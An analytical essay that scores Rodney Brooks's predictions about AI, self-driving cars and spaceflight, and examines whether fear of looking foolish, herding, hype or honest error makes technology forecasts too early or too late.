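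Brooks predicted in 2018 that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers on it. He counts this prediction as correct because large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT, became the big thing in 2023. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced their basic design, had appeared in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be LLMs. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

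In the Hacker News thread on *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, sashank_1509 called Brooks's claim "clearly false", arguing that an LLM is simply deep learning on a larger scale. Brooks's own explanation in January 2026 supports this criticism, since he wrote that LLMs are built on top of deep learning's networks, with many more layers.

His other predictions from 2018 also suggest that he had a successor to deep learning in mind. He expected the technical press to report the limits of deep learning by 2018, and the popular press to report by 2020 that its era was over. Investors would start to want something more than "X + Deep Learning" in 2021 at the earliest, and then the next big thing would come along. The 2020 prediction may count as a success, because it was about what the press would print and not whether the press would be right. But anyone who had believed those stories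 would have left deep learning just before it produced ChatGPT. Brooks deserves credit for getting the year right and for saying that the key paper already existed. But he was wrong about "beyond deep learning", which was the most informative part of the prediction.

Brooks judges another of his AI predictions more harshly than he needs to. He expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that carried long-term context and didn't easily fall into repeated patterns. In January 2024 he said ChatGPT had met the second condition but remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. Two years later he marked the prediction as too optimistic and said LLMs would need a separate mechanism for remembering events.

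ChatGPT began to keep facts about its users between conversations in 2024, and in 2025 it began to draw on their past chats as well. This memory is patchy, but it is long-term context in a product that people use, and it arrived on time. Brooks now asks for an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", which is much more than he asked for in 2018. He read his Waymo prediction strictly, which favored him, but an equally strict reading of this one counts against him.

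### Coding and science

In January 2025, Brooks listed things that the world was "not on the verge" of, including the end of coding as a job and the replacement of scientists by AI programs. He gave no dates, so the list can't be checked against a deadline. Since then, AI has come to write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and it has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

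Neither achievement contradicts what he wrote, because he was talking about jobs and allowed that the tasks within them might shift. People still work as programmers and scientists. But he based his doubts on the claim that LLMs are "essentially looking up the question in the weights", the numbers a network learns in training. A user called UniverseHacker objected at the time that LLMs could solve simple physics problems about situations he had just made up. A proof of an open problem is a stronger objection, since nobody had written down an answer for the model to look up. A reader who concluded from Brooks's list that AI would not soon do much of a programmer's or mathematician's work would have been badly wrong.

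AI's effect on employment is much harder to judge. In a January 2025 thread, one user told Brooks to try his argument on someone who had lost their job to an AI system, and another said it had become nearly impossible to find work as a copywriter. A third cited a count of at least 95,667 people laid off by US technology companies in 2024. A user called lolinder replied that higher interest rates and a change in the tax treatment of software development were enough to explain the layoffs, and that companies blamed AI because investors preferred that explanation. Another user suspected that firms would hire fewer people as their existing programmers got more done. In that case, a profession could shrink for years without AI obviously replacing anyone, and Brooks could still say that the job had not been eliminated.

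Brooks expects successful LLM products in the decade to 2036 to depend on models that can explain which data led to which outputs, and on mechanisms that keep the models "boxed in". The first time he used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for calling nonexistent functions in Apple's software. By January 2026 he was praising the "real progress" of coding assistants, and he took the links in answers from Google's Gemini as a sign that explanations were coming too. A link lets a reader check an answer but doesn't show which training data produced it, so the part of his prediction about explanations still lacks evidence.

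The other half looks better. Programmers can run the code an AI writes, and software can check a formal proof line by line, so people in both fields can use a model without trusting it. HomeBody is similar in that GPT Astra chooses from a fixed library of skills and gets feedback when one fails. But Brooks goes too far when he says that boxing models in is now "where the real action is", because a checker that rejects bad proofs still can't come up with a good one.

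### Spaceflight

Brooks predicted that suborbital tourist flights would become regular, at more than one a week, between 2022 and 2026. They will miss that window. Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024 and stopped to develop new vehicles. Blue Origin flew seven times in 2025 and planned to fly weekly, but announced in January 2026 that it would pause for two years to concentrate on the Moon. Brooks also predicted that people on Mars would use cargo sent ahead of them no earlier than 2032, and that a permanent colony would exist there no earlier than 2036. He meant these dates as a sober answer to SpaceX, but now calls them "wildly optimistic". In January 2026 he doubted that anyone would land on Mars before 2040. He still expects to mark both predictions as "not wrong", because he gave only the earliest possible dates.

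Brooks made no prediction about the biggest success in spaceflight, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, and he says he didn't foresee how often it would fly. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, growth of about 38% a year. About half of the launches were for SpaceX itself, mostly to build its Starlink internet network. Brooks had focused on answering the promises about Falcon 9's successor, Starship, which had still not reached orbit by January 2026.

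## Does the fear of looking foolish make forecasts too optimistic?

Economists had modelled something very similar to FOBAWTPALSL long before Brooks named it. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) described managers who copy each other's investments and ignore their own private information. This is bad for society, but it can be rational for the managers, who worry about their reputations in the job market. Managers who all made the same bad investment can "share the blame", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.

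Managers are blamed less for failing together because the model assumes that capable managers receive similar information, while poor ones receive random noise. Capable managers therefore tend to agree, and to be wrong together when they are unlucky, so a manager who fails alone looks like a poor one. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in this model would herd in almost every case even if the capable ones did not have similar information.

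A hypothetical example shows how the fear of looking foolish could make forecasts too optimistic. Suppose everyone expects humanoid robots to meet some deadline, but a researcher privately thinks there is a 70% chance that they will miss it. She would lose 1 unit of reputation if she were wrong along with everyone else, and 5 if she were wrong alone. If she goes along with the crowd, she has a 70% chance of losing 1, an average loss of 0.7. If she says what she thinks, she has a 30% chance of losing 5, an average loss of 1.5. So she predicts that the robots will be on time, although she thinks they are more than twice as likely to be late. Saying what she thinks would give her the smaller average loss only if she were more than 83% sure that they would be late.

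The same calculation works in reverse. If everyone expected the robots to be late and she was 70% sure they would be on time, she would still say "late". Fear for her reputation explains why she agrees with other people, but it can't explain why they all agree on a date that is too early. That requires doubters to lose more than enthusiasts for the same mistake. If an enthusiast who was wrong alone lost only 2 units, she would contradict a gloomy crowd once she was 67% sure, while a doubter would still need to be 83% sure to contradict a hopeful one, so forecasts would lean early.

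The example also leaves out what she might gain by being the only one who was right. If that earned her 2 units, speaking up would leave her only 0.1 units worse off on average, and she would do it. A well-known skeptic with a secure career and a popular blog is in roughly this position, unlike the young researchers Brooks worries about.

### Do doubters pay a higher price?

Brooks has met hostility. He remembers people in 2018 "taking great offense" at his forecast for electric cars, and Gwern later suggested replacing his scorecards with a rock. But in January 2025 he decided to make new predictions because "many many people" had told him how much they enjoyed the updates.

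The better evidence for Brooks's view is that enthusiasts suffer little for being wrong. Musk promised full self-driving year after year, and Brooks notes that lots of Tesla buyers paid cash for software that would supposedly let their cars work as taxis. Research on consumer reviews also offers some support. *Are Critics More Credible* (Kim and Goodman, 2023) found that people trust negative reviewers less than positive ones when the negative reviewers break a norm of giving positive feedback. If enthusiasm is the norm for new technology, skeptics would be trusted less than enthusiasts, as Brooks's view requires. But in 2018 Brooks wrote that nobody, including skeptics like himself, faced consequences for wrong predictions.

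Brooks's own mistakes show that hype can make a forecast too early. SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks doubled the wait from four years to eight, predicting no earlier than 2026, and admitted in January 2024 that he had still "bought into" Musk's hype. He had also predicted that taxi services using cars that people drove at other times would operate in ten cities no earlier than 2025. When Musk announced in 2024 that Tesla's taxis would be specially built vehicles, Brooks wrote, "I got suckered by his hype", and said the idea was unlikely to come true before 2050. In January 2026 he judged his predictions "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers had thought them very pessimistic.

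This looks more like anchoring than fear. Brooks probably wouldn't have published the list if he dreaded being called a pessimist. In anchoring, a forecaster starts from someone else's number and doesn't move far enough away from it. Doubling Musk's timetable sounds like a large correction, but it helps only if the timetable had some basis.

Brooks also describes a pessimistic forecast that he kept to himself. At the end of 2017 Bitcoin cost more than $12,000, which he thought was insane, and he almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He says he left the prediction out because he had no expertise in cryptocurrency. To an outsider, this would look just like FOBAWTPALSL, because a doubter stayed silent and avoided looking stupid later.

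### When doubt looks clever

People who are afraid of looking stupid sometimes become more critical, which is the opposite of what Brooks describes. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile and her co-author Glazebrook reported that people judged others' work more harshly when the experimenters had made them feel insecure about their intellect, or when they expected an audience of higher status than themselves (summarised in Justin Berg's chapter of *Creativity at Work*, edited by Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020). An expert speaking to a room full of investors and eminent colleagues could easily be in both situations.

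In 1983 Amabile published a study of whether harsh reviewers seem smarter. According to the journalist Clive Thompson, quoted in The Dish (2014), she showed 55 students excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer. She removed the reviewer's name and edited each excerpt to make a positive version and a negative one. The students thought the negative author was smarter ("by a lot," Amabile told Thompson), but also less warm and more cruel. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, negative reviewers seemed more expert even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful.

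If doubt impresses people, doubters have little reason to fear looking like a "wimpy techno-pessimist". But Amabile's experiments used book reviews, which can't turn out to be wrong five years later, so they don't test the fear of "looking stupid later", which may be the stronger half of the fear. Her result also conflicts with Kim and Goodman's unless the setting matters a great deal, which it probably does. According to a Rice Business article on film reviewers, an audience may see dissent as either a failure to understand film or a sign of unusual perception.

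Harsh critics can be bad forecasters, too. Berg asked circus professionals to predict how much audiences would like new acts. The managers, who choose the acts, were harsher than the creators, who invent them, and predicted no better than people who knew nothing about the circus. Creators were better at spotting novel acts that would succeed, but they overrated their own. Much the same could be true of technology, where the person who best understands an invention is often the one selling it.

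Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks fear of embarrassment makes people too calm. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that people who privately suspect AGI may be close will not say so, because they would look foolish if they seemed alarmed. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did.

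Brooks and Yudkowsky describe the same fear and disagree only about which opinion it suppresses. Both could be right about the people around them, because an investor surrounded by AI enthusiasts and a professor surrounded by skeptics would each find it safest to agree with their peers.

### Early forecasts without fear

Brooks gives several reasons other than fear for overly optimistic forecasts. The simplest is money. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay from August 2026, he writes of "hype-notists" who manipulate capital markets with their promises. A company that needs investors has a good reason to announce an early date even if nobody there fears seeming timid.

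He also thinks that many people are honestly mistaken. In 2017 he listed seven "sins" of predicting the future of AI, and in January 2025 he picked out four that he considered most relevant:

- People take performance for competence. If a person answers a difficult question well, it is reasonable to guess that they can do other things well. The same guess about a machine often goes wrong. Brooks thinks that humanoid robots invite it before they have done anything, simply because they look human.
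- People treat what they can't explain as magic, and so they see no limits to it. Isaac Newton spent half his working life on alchemy because he didn't know about atomic nuclei and couldn't see why chemistry would never produce gold.
- People expect exponential growth everywhere because computer chips have had it for sixty years. Chips in the 1960s used far more current than they needed to tell a 1 from a 0, so engineers could halve it again and again. A robot's motors are already close to their physical limits. Brooks thinks engineers might halve the size of a motor once without reducing the load it can lift, but certainly not twice.
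- People underestimate how long deployment takes. The US Air Force still flies the B-52H bomber, whose last example came off the production line in 1962, and expects to keep it until at least 2040.

Someone who commits these sins believes the early date and would give it in private too, while someone with FOBAWTPALSL would privately give a later date than the one they announce. Brooks doesn't separate the two. In the same post, he writes that the forecasting class is "deeply driven by FOBAWTPALSL" and that "the hype is driven by the four sins". If the sins are enough to produce the hype, it is unclear what the fear adds.

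The August 2026 essay develops the point about deployment by distinguishing four time scales. Brooks argues that people go wrong by jumping between them. New research takes ten to twenty years or more to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype takes months. In mid-2025 no San Francisco bus carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later almost every AI advertisement he found on a bus was for them. Software typically takes at least twenty years to spread. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer. As early as 1987, Brooks sat through a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway. Reshaping the world economy takes more than fifty years of use at scale.

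Once an idea works in the laboratory, major improvements come every six months, and a person who sees them could easily assume that customers will adopt the technology just as quickly. That seems a very good explanation of the car forecasts. But Brooks chose his examples to illustrate slowness, and he left out ChatGPT, an awkward case for him because it had hundreds of millions of users within three years of its release. He could reply that asking a chatbot for advice is much easier than rebuilding a business around one, and his figure of twenty years seems to refer to the harder task.

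People can also follow a crowd because they think it knows something they don't. Suppose only 20 of 100 investors like humanoid robots, but a few of those 20 happen to invest first. Some of the other 80 may take this as a sign that they have missed something and invest too, which persuades still more. They all end up in the same bad investment without anyone worrying about their reputation.

### Which way do forecasts err?

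If FOBAWTPALSL dominates the "prognosticator class", its forecasts should have had AI progress arriving sooner than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had progress arriving later than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

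Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was also too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Many people had accused him of falling for AI executives' hype in his original article.

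The Forecasting Research Institute found the same kind of error earlier. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These results are hard to reconcile with a fear that makes forecasters in general too optimistic, although they cover only eighteen months, when progress was unusually fast. They fit commercial interest better, since the only group whose forecasts were too early was company leaders, who had something to sell. But company leaders also see unreleased models, which may be why they were nearly right.

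People working on self-driving cars were more doubtful than their bosses' promises suggested. In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. He made a dozen such bets, because everyone he spoke to disagreed with him, and lost them. Most people he knew in technology thought a 50% chance was too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars called it crazy. He saw wild optimism only in company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk.

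These insiders told Christiano what they thought, and plenty of people were willing to bet on it, so they don't seem to be the frightened doubters Brooks describes, who know better but let the executives do the talking. On AGI, by contrast, Christiano found that the AI researchers he most respected thought a 30% chance of AI transforming the economy by July 2033 was too low. A rule that insiders are always carried away, or always sober, would have failed in one of the two fields. After losing his bets, Christiano guessed that ten of the biggest cities would have the cars in about two and a half years, or early 2026. Waymo passed ten cities during 2026, so his second forecast was close.

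The difference between cars and AI may be partly due to what people were predicting. The car executives gave dates for vehicles on the road, while many AI forecasts were about what a model could do in a test. AI's abilities could easily arrive earlier than most people expect, and its effects later. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took roughly this view in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of the effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

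This explains a lot, but not why superforecasters also underestimated revenue, which measures what customers actually buy. Another difference, Christiano suggested, is that a driver has to react immediately and almost never make a serious mistake, whereas a programmer can run tests and think again. An AI that is wrong one time in fifty could be very useful to a programmer, even though that error rate would be lethal in a taxi. Forecasters who learned from cars that the last bit of reliability takes many years may have applied that lesson to work that doesn't need such high reliability.

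Opinion about AGI has also shifted repeatedly. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how people came to expect AGI sooner in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then later again in the second half of the year. The AI skeptic Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, was astonished by how much the mood had changed. He doubted that many people would still "publicly disagree" with his prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Some people may have become more skeptical for poor reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that readers who had moved towards their position out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might not have understood that position.

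These swings look like herding in one direction and then the other, which the reputational model allows, but everyone was also reacting to the same news. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2015) criticised researchers for concluding that traders were copying each other because they had made similar decisions.

### "This time is different"

A reader of the August 2026 essay asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, suggesting that the car took fifty years to become commonplace but generative AI might take ten. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. He said the reader wanted to be special, alive at the golden time "when Jesus returns", and that the comment proved his point about the "will to believe".

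Brooks counts seven decades of predictions that machines were about to match people, all of them wrong. He can fairly cite this record, and anyone making the prediction again should have to explain what has changed. But a run of failures makes success unlikely but still possible. Under a rule of thumb devised by the mathematician Laplace, something that has failed to happen in seven decades has a one in nine chance of happening in the next decade. Forecasters should then adjust that estimate up or down using evidence about the technology itself. AI's recent proofs of open mathematical problems are a kind of evidence that forecasters in 1997 or 2011 did not have.

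The reader had also asked whether new technologies now spread faster than they used to, which Brooks could have answered with data. Instead, he guessed at the reader's motives. Even if he guessed correctly, people can hope for something that is going to happen anyway. If disagreeing with Brooks proves a will to believe, nobody can ever give him a reason to change his mind. His opponents could likewise say that he has spent years building a reputation as a skeptic and can't bear to give it up, but that wouldn't make his dates wrong.

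### Separating fear from error

A better test, based on the sealed envelope, would be to ask the same experts to predict the dates of the same events twice, once anonymously with a prize for accuracy and once for publication under their names. If FOBAWTPALSL is at work, the published dates will be earlier than the anonymous ones. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, they will be later. If the experts are honestly mistaken, the two sets of dates will match, even if both are too early. Executives would have to form a separate group, because commercial interest would also make them publish earlier dates.

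Brooks offers no comparison of this kind. To test whether doubters really risk looking more foolish than enthusiasts, the researchers could also tell half the experts that their readers were enthusiasts and the other half that their readers were skeptics. Ordinary conformity would make the first group's published dates earlier and the second group's later by about the same amount. Brooks's argument requires a larger shift in the first group.
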